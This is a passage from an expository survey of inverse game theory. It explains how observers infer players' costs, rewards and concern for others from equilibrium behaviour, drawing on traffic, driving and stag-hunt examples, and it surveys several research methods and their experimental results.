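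They illustrate it on a four-by-four grid with 48 one-way roads and ten players, who make all 240 possible trips between two junctions. The inferred costs reproduce the flows almost perfectly, with a total difference of about 0.000008. The costs themselves are less accurate, with a typical error of about 0.4 for congestion costs and 3.2 for base costs, when the true values of both lie between 2 and 10.

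Some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose the observer adds 1 to the base cost of every road into a junction and subtracts 1 from every road out of it. Routes through the junction cost the same as before, routes that end there all cost 1 more, and routes that start there all cost 1 less, so no player has a reason to change route. This is the network version of the uncertainty about when a player receives its rewards in a Markov game.

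The main tests used grids of up to five by five and a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with two, five or ten players. Flow errors never exceeded about a millionth. However, in half of the settings each road had enough capacity for all the players, so the shared constraint had no effect. The rest limited each road to half the traffic, which forced some roads to be full. The largest of these were slow when players had different costs. With ten players, only six of ten trials finished on the five-by-five grid, and none had finished on the Sioux Falls network when the paper appeared.

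These tests also compared flows on the same trips the method had used to infer the costs, and the simulated players had equal multipliers, as the method assumes. Good results therefore show that the method can reproduce behaviour when its assumptions hold. Allen and colleagues leave unequal multipliers for future work.

### Estimating what happened as well as why

Residual methods treat the data as exact, so a small measurement error near a limit can hide the fact that the limit was holding users back. Suppose both users have a = 2 and draw 0.5 on two days running. The meter shows 0.49 for each user on the first day and 0.51 on the second. If the observer assumes that a₁ and a₂ are equal, the total residual is smallest at a = 0.51, where it is 0.0004. At the true value it is 0.06, because the pipe is never exactly full in the readings, so any large multiplier violates complementary slackness.

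The observer could instead look for an equilibrium close to the readings. The best fit has both users drawing 0.5 on both days, which is consistent with any a of at least 0.5. This answer is less precise, but it includes the true value.

*Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to moving vehicles. The method searches jointly for cost weights, a trajectory and multipliers. It chooses the trajectory that makes the noisy measurements most likely among those that satisfy every player's first-order conditions exactly. This also yields estimates of unmeasured quantities, such as the cars' speeds.

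The joint search is harder than minimizing the residual because the unknown weights now multiply unknown positions. This makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a poor solution. Peters and colleagues first fit a physically possible trajectory without requiring equilibrium and start the full search from there.

Their main test has two simulated cars heading for opposite sides of an open area. Each car's cost is a weighted sum of five terms: distance from its goal, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. The constraints are the laws of motion, with a separate multiplier for each player at each time step. Avoiding collisions is a cost, not a hard constraint. They say their method extends to shared constraints, but they leave these out for clarity.

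They generated 40 recordings at each of 22 noise levels and compared their method with a residual method that first smoothed the recordings. Both methods recovered the weights when there was no noise, but the residual method got worse quickly as noise increased. Sometimes its weights defined a game for which the solver couldn't find a trajectory.

| Measurements | Residual method: failures out of 880 | Joint method: failures out of 880 |
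|---|---|---|
| Position, heading and speed | 104 | 0 |
| Position and heading only | 218 | 0 |

The joint method was also more accurate in a five-car motorway scenario. Hiding the cars' speeds barely changed the error in the residual method's weights but made its predicted trajectories much worse, because some weights affect the trajectory more than others. The joint method fits the trajectory directly, which penalizes errors in those influential weights more heavily.

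*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, applied the joint method to interactions still in progress. From five of 25 time steps, the method predicted the next ten better than the residual method did from 15. In one example, a car turns early to avoid a later conflict. The joint method infers a modest penalty for being close to other cars, because its model includes the future encounter. The residual method uses only the steps observed so far, when the cars are still far apart, so it infers an extreme penalty and predicts that the cars will rush away from each other. The residual method is faster, however, because fixing the states and controls in advance leaves a simpler, convex problem.

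All these recordings came from simulated equilibria with the same cost terms the methods assumed. The tests therefore measure resistance to noise and missing data, but not whether real drivers play an equilibrium. The equilibria are also open-loop, meaning each driver commits to a whole sequence of controls at the start. Li, Chiu and colleagues argue in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* that feedback equilibria, where players respond to the current state, can express more kinds of behaviour.

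*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) includes hard constraints. Its method starts with an estimate of the other players' objectives, computes a generalized Nash equilibrium, and calculates how the predicted trajectory would change if the estimate changed. It then adjusts the estimate to fit the observations better. In two simulated traffic scenarios, this did better than existing methods, both game-theoretic and not. Another option would be to measure directly how much each player could have gained by deviating, but *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* leaves extending this to generalized equilibria for future work.

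### When the first-order conditions aren't enough

The KKT conditions guarantee an equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in its own choice (each extra unit adds no more than the one before) and its permitted choices form a convex set. The pipe example has both properties, and there even an approximate solution guarantees an approximate equilibrium. If the users respect the limit, stationarity is off by at most r, and the product in complementary slackness is at most c, then neither user can gain more than r + c by deviating, because neither can change its draw by more than 1. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves a similar result for a wider class of games, in which satisfying the conditions to within ε guarantees a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. When the payoffs are inferred, the guarantee applies only to the inferred game.

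Driving is rarely so simple, because a car can pass an obstacle on either side. Suppose a driver will pass another car and chooses how far to swerve, with y measuring the sideways distance. Leaving the lane costs y², and closeness to the other car costs −w ln(0.25 + y²), the same logarithmic form that Peters and colleagues use. With w = 1, the slope of the total cost is

2y − 2y/(0.25 + y²),

which is zero at y = 0 and at about y = ±0.87. Swerving to either side costs 0.75, while driving straight on costs 1.39. Driving straight on satisfies the first-order condition but costs more than any small swerve.

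This also affects inference. Going straight on is optimal only if w is at most 0.25, but it satisfies the first-order condition for every value of w. An observer who sees the driver go straight on and checks only that condition could conclude that the driver strongly wants to keep its distance, when the behaviour implies that this preference is weak.

Checking that no small change would help rules out this mistake, but it isn't enough to establish an equilibrium. If the driver slightly preferred to pass on the left, there would still be no small change that improved on passing on the right. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* calls a profile where no small change would help a local generalized Nash equilibrium.

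### A preferred path or a forced swerve?

Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, study a class of games where they can characterize the costs exactly. The state changes linearly with the players' controls, plus normally distributed noise. Player i's cost is the expected sum over time of

xᵀQᵢx + lᵢᵀx + uᵢᵀRᵢu,

where x is the state after each step and uᵢ is the player's control. (In the last term, u stands for uᵢ.) The linear term lᵢ describes where the player wants to be. For example, a car that wants to stay near position r has the cost (x − r)² = x² − 2rx + r², so its linear term is −2r.

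The shared constraints are linear in the expected state. A limit on the probability of a collision doesn't have this form, but a stricter linear constraint can replace it. The observer knows the constraints, the dynamics and the players' full policies, and assumes that all players have the same multipliers. Ren and Kamgarpour also assume that each player's problem has no duality gap, which makes the optimality conditions sufficient as well as necessary.

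The characterization relies on the fact that a multiplier times a linear constraint is itself linear in the state. It therefore acts like an extra linear cost. If c contains the coefficients of the constraint, player i behaves as if there were no constraint and its linear term were

l̄ᵢ = lᵢ + cμ.

This lets Ren and Kamgarpour infer the costs in three steps:

1. Working backwards from the last time step, they find Qᵢ, Rᵢ and the combined term l̄ᵢ. The policies determine a set of linear equations that these must satisfy, and bounds on Qᵢ and Rᵢ exclude the all-zero solution.
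2. They find multipliers that are non-negative, respect the constraints, and are zero wherever a constraint has room to spare.
3. They subtract cμ from l̄ᵢ to get lᵢ, the player's own preference.

The last step is meant to show whether a car turned because its driver preferred that path or because the constraint forced it to. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 unit to the side of another car's path, and the observer sees it at y = 1. If its cost is (y − r)², the stationarity condition is 2(1 − r) = μ. If the driver wanted to be at r = 0, then μ = 2 and the constraint forced the car to swerve. If the driver wanted to be at r = 1, then μ = 0 and the car was on their preferred path. In both cases the combined linear term is −2r − μ = −2.

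The two drivers therefore follow identical policies, and no method that uses only the policy, the dynamics and the constraint can tell them apart. This is the same problem as with the full pipe, and a common multiplier doesn't solve it. Ren and Kamgarpour's formula for the multipliers includes the starting state and the constraint, but no term for a preferred path. In this example it would give r = 0 for both drivers, which is right only for the one who was forced to swerve. Ren and Kamgarpour acknowledge that both the costs and the multipliers may have several solutions, and they leave the question of when these are identifiable to future work.

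Ren and Kamgarpour tested the method on 100 random games in which three players moved along a line for 20 steps, trying to get close to zero while staying at least 0.5 apart on average. The inferred costs and multipliers closely reproduced the policies and trajectories in all 100 games. But every player wanted to be at the same known place, so the test didn't cover cases such as drivers who prefer different paths. They also bound how much performance can drop when the inferred costs are used with different dynamics, but only for games without shared constraints.

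More varied observations can separate the two explanations. If the same driver goes to y = 0 when the road is empty, the other car must have forced the swerve, but if the driver stays at y = 1, they prefer that path. Similarly, watching the water users with a pipe of capacity 5 would show that each wants 2. Both comparisons require that the players' preferences stay the same and that the observer knows the constraint. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) covers the case where the constraint is unknown and must be inferred from the players' behaviour.

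## Why is it harder when interests partly agree and partly conflict?

In a two-player zero-sum game, it hardly matters which equilibrium the players use, because every equilibrium gives each player the same expected reward. In a common-reward game, the players agree on which equilibrium is best. When interests are mixed, an observer can't rely on either fact. Pooling records from different groups is then risky, and it is hard to tell whether players who cooperate care about each other or only about themselves.

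### What the equilibria have in common

Suppose player 2 pays player 1 the amount f(x, y) when they use strategies x and y, and that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. Murhekar and Sharma (2023), in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision*, give a short proof that the payment is the same in both. In the first equilibrium, player 1 can't gain by switching to x₂ and player 2 can't pay less by switching to y₂, so

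f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₂).

The same reasoning about the second equilibrium gives

f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₁).

When joined, the chains begin and end with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. The pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are therefore also equilibria, so the players can take their strategies from different equilibria. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that the set of equilibria is convex, because equilibrium strategies are the solutions of a linear program. An average of two equilibrium strategies is therefore also an equilibrium strategy.

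If two groups play different equilibria of the same zero-sum game, a learner that averages each player's behaviour over both groups still gets an equilibrium. A learner that recovers the right rewards and solves the game will get the demonstrators' value, whichever equilibrium it finds, but its behaviour may differ from the demonstrators'. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) points out that zero-sum equilibria can differ in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, and in how well they do against imperfect opponents.

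These results hold only for two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff.

When all players share the same reward, the joint plan with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium, since no player could do better under any plan. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* notes that this plan is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other plan would make one player better off without making another worse off. An observer who trusts the players to have found the best plan can treat them as a single decision maker.

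Even players who share the same reward may fail to find the best joint plan. The climbing game, a test in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), has one equilibrium that gives a reward of 11 and another that gives 7. If only one player switches from the second equilibrium to its action in the first, the reward drops to −30, so learners can get stuck at 7. An observer who assumed they had found the best plan would then wrongly infer that the outcome with a reward of 11 is worth no more than the one they reached.

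The penalty game from the same paper shows that a shared reward doesn't make equilibria interchangeable. The game has two best plans, each worth 10, and in both, one player uses its first action and the other its third. If the players follow different plans, they use the same action and receive a penalty, which is −100 in the hardest version.

In the battle of the sexes, two players want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers a concert and player 2 prefers a match.

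| | Player 2: concert | Player 2: match |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the match, but each favours a different player. If player 1 follows the first equilibrium and player 2 follows the second, they go to different places and get nothing.

| | Two-player zero-sum | Common reward | Mixed interests |
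|---|---|---|---|
| Do all equilibria pay the same? | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Can players combine strategies from different equilibria? | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Do players agree on the best equilibrium? | They are indifferent | Yes | Not always |

### Pooling different equilibria

Suppose a record covers many pairs of friends with these payoffs. Half the pairs always go to the concert, and half always go to the match. Each player gets 1.5 on average.

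In the record, each player goes to the concert half the time. A learner that copies each player separately matches these frequencies perfectly, but the copies choose independently, so they meet at the concert on a quarter of evenings, meet at the match on another quarter, and miss each other on the rest. Each gets 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, half of what the demonstrators got. The copies are also not in equilibrium, although every pair of choices in the record was an exact equilibrium. Player 1 could get 1 by always going to the concert, so the Nash gap is 0.25.

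The pooled joint behaviour, however, is a correlated equilibrium. If a coin toss sends both friends to the same place, neither gains by going elsewhere. A learner could reproduce this if its policies share a signal, such as the coin or the date, but not if they choose independently.

The same problem arises in the stag hunt. If everyone always hunts stag in half of the villages and hare in the other half, the villagers earn 3.5 on average. Two copies of a policy that independently hunt stag half the time earn 2.5 on average, which is less than in any equilibrium of the game, and their Nash gap is 0.5.

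Pooling also distorts the inferred rewards. An observer who treats the friends' 50–50 frequencies as one mixed equilibrium must conclude that each player is indifferent between going to the concert and going to the match. If an evening apart is worth 0, this means each friend likes the two outings equally, so the inferred game has no conflict of interest. For the hunters, the same mistake gives a hare a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2 instead of 3.

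The joint record can reveal the mistake. Players in a single Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so at these frequencies the friends would miss each other half the time, but in the record they never do. Correlation doesn't prove that there are several equilibria, though, because the players may be responding to something the observer can't see, such as the weather. *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (2020) develops a test for dynamic games in which players' private information is correlated. The test matches players' decisions across different periods of the same game and checks whether they are correlated.

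Economists face this problem when they combine data from many markets. *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples* (2020) notes that they often assume firms in the same state behave the same way in every market and period, and that this assumption can plausibly fail. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a test by Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi that rejected this assumption for the US Portland cement industry. A rejection could mean that the markets are in different equilibria or that their payoffs differ in ways the data don't show. Distinguishing these explanations requires a further assumption about which variables affect payoffs.

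Several equilibria can also be useful if the observer recognises them. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that variation across markets can identify the sign of the firms' effects on each other, much as combining a stag village with a hare village in the earlier example narrowed the hunters' possible payoffs. In machine learning, *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) also warns that demonstrations of mixed-interest tasks may contain different equilibria.

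### Self-interest or concern for the other?

Two hunters who hunt stag together may care about each other, or each may only want a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Suppose hunter i maximises uᵢ + w uⱼ, where uᵢ is the hunter's own payoff, uⱼ is the partner's, and w is the weight the hunter gives to the partner's payoff. A selfish hunter has w = 0, an altruistic one has a positive w, and a spiteful one has a negative w.

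If both hunt stag, each values the outcome at 4 + 4w. A hunter who switches to hare gets 3 and leaves the partner with nothing, so the hunter values switching at 3. Staying is at least as good if w ≥ −1/4. If both hunt hare, each values the outcome at 3 + 3w and would value switching to stag at 3w, so staying is better for every w. Seeing both hunt stag therefore rules out only fairly strong spite, and seeing both hunt hare rules out no value of w. The friend who always goes along to the other's favourite event needn't be generous either, since going along is a best response for any w ≥ −1/2.

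This ambiguity doesn't matter much in zero-sum and common-reward games. The sum uᵢ + w uⱼ equals (1 − w)uᵢ in a zero-sum game and (1 + w)uᵢ in a common-reward game, so as long as w is between −1 and 1, it only rescales the payoffs and doesn't affect behaviour. With mixed interests, w changes which actions are best, and an observer who gets it wrong will make wrong predictions.

In some games, cooperation does reveal concern for others. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 3 + 3w and could get 4 by defecting, so mutual cooperation requires w ≥ 1/3. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) measures how much concern a game requires. It adds a multiple of the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff, and finds the smallest multiple for which some equilibrium achieves the highest total. This is 0 for the stag hunt and the battle of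 the sexes, where selfish players can already reach the highest total. For this prisoner's dilemma it is 1/2, which corresponds to w = 1/3. Observers can therefore learn about concern from cooperation only in games where selfish players wouldn't cooperate, and they need to know the players' own payoffs to recognise such games.

An experimenter who controls the partner can learn more. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunter 1 prefers stag when

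4q(1 + w) ≥ 3.

A selfish hunter joins the stag hunt once q reaches 3/4, while one with w = 1 joins at 3/8, so varying q can distinguish them. Bergerault and colleagues prove that varying the other side's policy is sometimes necessary. They construct games where watching a player respond to one fixed policy, for any length of time, can't distinguish between some rewards, even though the other side should play differently depending on which is true. Their algorithm instead chooses policies that draw informative responses.

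Even this fails if the observer doesn't know the value x of a hare. The condition for joining becomes 4q(1 + w) ≥ x, so a hunter with w = 1 and x = 3 behaves exactly like a selfish one with x = 1.5, and both join once q reaches 3/8. The observer can tell them apart if they have a partner with different interests. Suppose a second partner gets 8 from a share in the stag, while hunter 1 still gets 4. The altruistic hunter now joins at q = 1/4, but the selfish one still joins only at 3/8.

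Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea in Markov games with n players per group. Player i's reward is

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (wᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ rₖ(s, aₖ), summing over the other players k in the group.

Each player knows the others' rewards and has one weight that stays the same in every group. If every weight is −1, the game is zero-sum, and if every weight is n − 1, all the players share one reward. In this model, a player can't change the others' rewards in the current step, so a player's concern for the others shows only in how that player steers the game towards later states.

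Their main theorem assumes soft equilibrium with a known rationality parameter, and n + 1 players who each appear in two groups. If the two groups give each player sufficiently different transition probabilities, the observer can identify every weight exactly and every player's own rewards up to a constant. If the observer assumed a wrong weight, they would have to adjust the player's own rewards to compensate, and an adjustment that fits one group would fail in the other because the partners there have different rewards. Each partner's rewards must also vary across states or actions, because no behaviour can show whether a player cares about a partner who is equally happy in every state and with every action.

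One experiment compared two Bayesian methods on random games with 512 states, where groups of three came from a pool of four players. Random guessing would give an error of 1. With the same total amount of data, one method's error in the weights fell from 0.352 with data from one group to 0.024 with data from four. The other method, which computes a soft equilibrium for each candidate reward, had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. Data from one group can therefore be more informative than one might expect from the theory, although this second method did less well in four-player games. It also relies on each reward having a single soft equilibrium, which isn't guaranteed.

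Villin and Dimitrakakis used a simulated kitchen to measure the harm misattribution does. The kitchen has three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. One likes delivering meals, one likes cooking them, and the third likes both. After inferring the chefs' rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner that gave the remaining chef's inferred rewards a weight they chose. They then compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards.

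| Method and data | Error in weights | Error in own rewards | Error in the chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Their method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Haynam and colleagues' method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the demonstrated behaviour, one pair | – | – | 0.548 |

With Haynam and colleagues' method, making the AI more altruistic didn't help the chef, and sometimes did harm, because the AI was wrong about what the chef wanted. The first two rows are the clearest evidence for using several groups, since only the data differ. But the simulated chefs followed the assumed reward model exactly, while real people may be kind to some colleagues and not to others, which would violate the assumption of one weight per person.

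### Assuming a particular kind of solution

Lin and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about how the two players settled on their behaviour. Each of their five problems uses a different assumption:

- **Cooperative strategy:** the players choose the joint action with the highest total payoff, even if one of them could gain by deviating.
- **Utilitarian correlated equilibrium:** they play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.
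- **Utilitarian Nash equilibrium:** they play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff.
- **Coordination equilibrium:** they play a Nash equilibrium that gives each player the most it could get from any joint action.
- **Adversarial equilibrium:** they play a Nash equilibrium in which neither player would be worse off if the other changed its action.

In a Markov game, the condition must hold in every state, with Q-values in place of payoffs.

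What the observer concludes can depend on the choice. Suppose the observer knows every payoff in the stag hunt except x, the value of a hare.

| Assumption | If both hunt stag | If both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| Any Nash equilibrium | x ≤ 4 | x ≥ 0 |
| Cooperative strategy | x ≤ 4 | x ≥ 4 |
| Utilitarian correlated or Nash equilibrium | x ≤ 4 | x ≥ 4 |
| Coordination equilibrium | x ≤ 4 | x ≥ 4 |
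| Adversarial equilibrium | No value fits | x ≥ 0 |

The true value is 3. When both hunt hare, four of the five assumptions rule out this value because they imply that the hunters would have hunted stag if that were better for them. An observer who held one of these four assumptions would conclude that hunting hare is at least as good as hunting stag whatever the partner does, and would miss that the hunters are stuck with a worse outcome. With the true payoffs, the same game has a coordination equilibrium, where both hunt stag, and an adversarial equilibrium, where both hunt hare.

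Correlated choices within a state rule out a single Nash equilibrium, so Lin and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that the players' actions can't reveal which kind of solution they are using. But a record of two hunters taking hares doesn't show whether they are content with that outcome or stuck in it.

In the battle of the sexes, none of the five assumptions singles out one way to play. Lin and colleagues state that the cooperative and the two utilitarian solutions are always unique, but in this game both outings have a total payoff of 3. The game has no coordination equilibrium because the players' favourite outcomes differ, and no adversarial equilibrium because in every equilibrium each player would be hurt if the other went to the wrong place.

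Their main tests used two small grid games in which two agents walk home, with a reward of 1 for arriving. A collision usually sends both back to where they were. The agents have separate homes in one game and a shared home, behind barriers, in the other. Lin and colleagues computed policies for each kind of solution except the adversarial one, then tried to recover the rewards. They compared their methods with one that assumes only a Nash equilibrium and one that treats the other agent as part of the environment. These are the errors for the first grid, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

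| How the agents played | Matching assumption | Any Nash equilibrium | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

The matching method was far more accurate every time, and the second grid gave similar results. In the last row, though, the agents really were in a Nash equilibrium, yet the method that assumed one did no better than on the cooperative data, so a correct assumption about equilibrium doesn't fully explain the results. Lin and colleagues' method for this case imposes the same equilibrium inequalities but chooses differently among the rewards that satisfy them. It favours those under which the observed play has a high total value and the agents could gain little by cooperating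 for one step. It can also include what the observer already knows about the game. Lin and colleagues attribute the results partly to strong prior information, noise-free movement and exact equilibrium policies. They didn't try each of their five methods on data from the others, so the tests don't show how much harm it does to confuse, say, a coordination equilibrium with a cooperative strategy.

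One test of the adversarial assumption used a simplified soccer game, where the unknown rewards reflect each player's estimate of its chance of scoring from each position. The results depended heavily on prior information. With the most informative prior, a player using the inferred rewards won 25.3% of games and lost 24.8% against one using the true rewards, and the rest were draws. With the least informative prior, it won none and lost 32.4%.

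All five methods also need both players' complete policies. In the first grid, which has 72 states, Lin and colleagues replaced the policies in some states with uniformly random play to simulate missing observations. One missing state raised the error for the utilitarian Nash case from 0 to 0.052, and ten raised it to 0.116, which is higher than the plain Nash method's error with complete policies.

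*General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) infers rewards without complete policies or a known kind of solution, if the players respond softly, meaning that they favor actions with higher expected reward but don't always choose the best one. The method approximates the rewards and the laws of motion around each recorded trajectory, which gives a simpler game whose equilibrium it can calculate directly. It then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Because it never searches for equilibria far from the data, the observer doesn't have to say how the players would choose among them. Neumeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can bias the inferred rewards. A good fit near the recorded trajectories also doesn't rule out a distant equilibrium that a learner might later choose.

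## How can rationalizing rewards be computed?

Finding payoffs that make a known profile an equilibrium is usually much easier than finding an equilibrium for known payoffs. For a known profile, the equilibrium condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs. Solving a linear program, a standard optimization problem with fast algorithms, either finds payoffs that satisfy these inequalities or shows that none exist.

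In the forward problem, the probabilities are the unknowns. A player's expected payoff depends on products of its own probabilities and the other players', so the equilibrium conditions aren't linear. With two players, the conditions become linear once we know which actions each player uses. But if each player has 20 actions, there are about a million possible sets of actions per player and about a trillion pairs of sets. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and lies at the end of a path that can be extremely long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them.

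Correlated equilibria avoid this difficulty because the unknown is a single joint distribution rather than a product of separate strategies. Linear programs can find such an equilibrium from the payoffs, or payoffs from the equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015), in *Inverse Game Theory: Learning Utilities in Succinct Games*, conclude that a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is hard to compute but easy to rationalize. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, argues that people and firms also follow procedures, so if no algorithm can find Nash equilibria in general, neither can they. The difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium is therefore a reason to doubt that observed players are in one.

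The inverse problem is this easy only if the observer knows the profile. An observer who sees a few actions in each of many different situations may have to solve the forward game for every candidate set of payoffs. *What game are we playing?* (2017) solves the game as part of learning. Its model predicts a payoff matrix from the context and computes the soft equilibrium of that matrix. Because the calculation is differentiable, the learner can use errors in the predicted actions to adjust the payoffs. The model can then predict play in new contexts, but it must compute a new equilibrium each time the payoffs change, and a general-sum game may have several equilibria. Other methods avoid solving the forward game, for example by holding the other players' policies fixed and treating each player's problem as a single-agent one.

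### Matching the demonstrators' regret

*Computational Rationalization*, which Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell first released in 2011, predicts behaviour directly and estimates the payoffs as a by-product. It assumes that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of K known features of the outcome, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use. The observer doesn't know the weights w, which are the same for all players. Behaviour is a distribution σ over joint actions, so players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

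A deviation f is a rule such as "whenever you would hunt stag, hunt hare instead". Its regret is what the player would gain on average by following it. If r_f(σ) lists the average change in each feature, the regret is r_f(σ) · w, which is linear in the weights. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate r_f for every deviation from the recorded behaviour σ̃.
2. Require the prediction σ̂ to have no more regret than the record under any weights, so that max r_f(σ̂) · w ≤ max r_f(σ̃) · w for every w, where each maximum runs over the deviations.
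3. Replace these infinitely many conditions with an equivalent finite set, in which each r_f(σ̂) is a weighted average of the vectors from the record.
4. Choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that qualify.

The third step has a geometric explanation. If we plot the regret vectors from the record as points, the largest regret under w is how far the points extend in the direction of w. A predicted vector outside their convex hull would extend further than all of them in some direction w, so the prediction would have more regret than the record under those weights.

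Because the condition holds for every weight vector w, it holds for the true weights. So if the record is accurate and the players were in a correlated equilibrium, the prediction is also a correlated equilibrium under the true payoffs, even though the observer doesn't know them. This guarantee requires that the features determine the payoffs and that anyone copying the prediction has a signal to coordinate on.

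Suppose both hunters always hunt stag. The observer knows that a share in a stag, a hare and a failed stag hunt are worth 4, 3 and 0 units, but not what a unit is worth. In the record, switching from stag to hare has a regret of −1 unit, and switching from hare to stag has a regret of 0 because nobody hunts hare. The prediction's regrets must then lie between −1 and 0. This is the distribution with the highest entropy:

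| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 0.144 | 0.279 |

When a hunter is signaled to hunt stag, there is a 75% chance that the partner also hunts stag, so the hunter would gain nothing by switching to hare. The prediction is a correlated equilibrium, but each hunter expects only 3 units, while the observed hunters get 4. Matching regret preserves the players' incentives but not how often they take each action.

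If the observer also doesn't know how the value of a hare compares with that of a share in a stag, the two become separate features. Then the only distribution that qualifies is the one where both players always hunt stag. The prediction has to match the recorded play more closely because it must have low regret under more possible payoffs.

The solution always has the form

σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ λ_f · r_f(a)), summing over deviations f,

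so joint actions with high regret are unlikely. Each λ_f is a vector of feature weights, and an average of these vectors is the estimate of w. In the first hunters' example, λ_f is 0.22 for each hunter's switch from stag to hare and 0 for the other deviations. When both hunt stag, each would lose 1 by switching, so this outcome has a weight of exp(0.44) ≈ 1.55. When only one does, the stag hunter would gain 3, so the weight is exp(−0.66) ≈ 0.52. A joint hare hunt has a weight of 1.

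The algorithm finds the λ_f by repeatedly making a prediction, comparing the prediction's regrets with those in the record, and adjusting the λ_f. It never has to solve a game for its Nash equilibria.

With a limited record, the observer needs only the average regrets, not the probability of every joint action. Waugh and colleagues prove that

(2/ε²) ln(2DK/δ)

observations are enough, where D is the number of deviations. With probability at least 1 − δ, sampling error then adds no more than ε to the regret, multiplied by a factor that depends on the scale of the features and weights. Seven drivers with four routes each have 16,384 joint actions but only 84 switches from one route to another. With four features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,900 observations are enough. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of joint actions but require only about 27 more observations.

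A driver could also make several of these switches at once, but the longer 2013 version proves that the regret from doing so is at most the number of actions times the largest regret from a single switch.

The experiment used such a game, in which seven simulated drivers went home at rush hour. They cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel, and played an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen for its high total payoff. The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. Estimating the probability of each joint action directly did better, but only after about 10,000 observations.

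Waugh and colleagues then changed the game and predicted behaviour in the new version. They compared their method with a logistic model based on the payoff features. They scored both by log-loss, which is lower when a prediction assigns more probability to what the drivers do. The true distribution would score about 2.7.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
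| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Regret matching did better every time. A method that learned only how often each combination of routes occurred couldn't have made these predictions, because it would have had no data on the new highway or the eighth driver. But the simulated drivers had the kind of payoffs the method assumes, so the results provide little evidence about whether real drivers keep their regret low. The later version also includes data on hotel chains entering markets in Texas.

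### Games too large to write down

Each step of this algorithm generally requires a sum over every joint action, which is impractical with many players. With thirty hunters and two actions each, one hunter's payoff table has about a billion entries. Kuleshov and Schrijvers study succinct games, where a short list of parameters determines all the payoffs. In a graphical game, for example, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. If the hunters stand in a ring and only adjacent hunters affect each other, each hunter's table has eight entries.

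In their framework, a joint action triggers certain events, each worth vᵢ(o) to player i, and the payoff is the sum of these values. If the players are in a Nash equilibrium, then for every action aᵢ that player i uses and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ vᵢ(o) [Pr(o | aᵢ) − Pr(o | aᵢ′)] ≥ 0, summing over events o.

The probabilities come from the other players' observed strategies, so only the values are unknown. If the observer can calculate each probability efficiently, the linear program stays small no matter how large the full payoff table would be.

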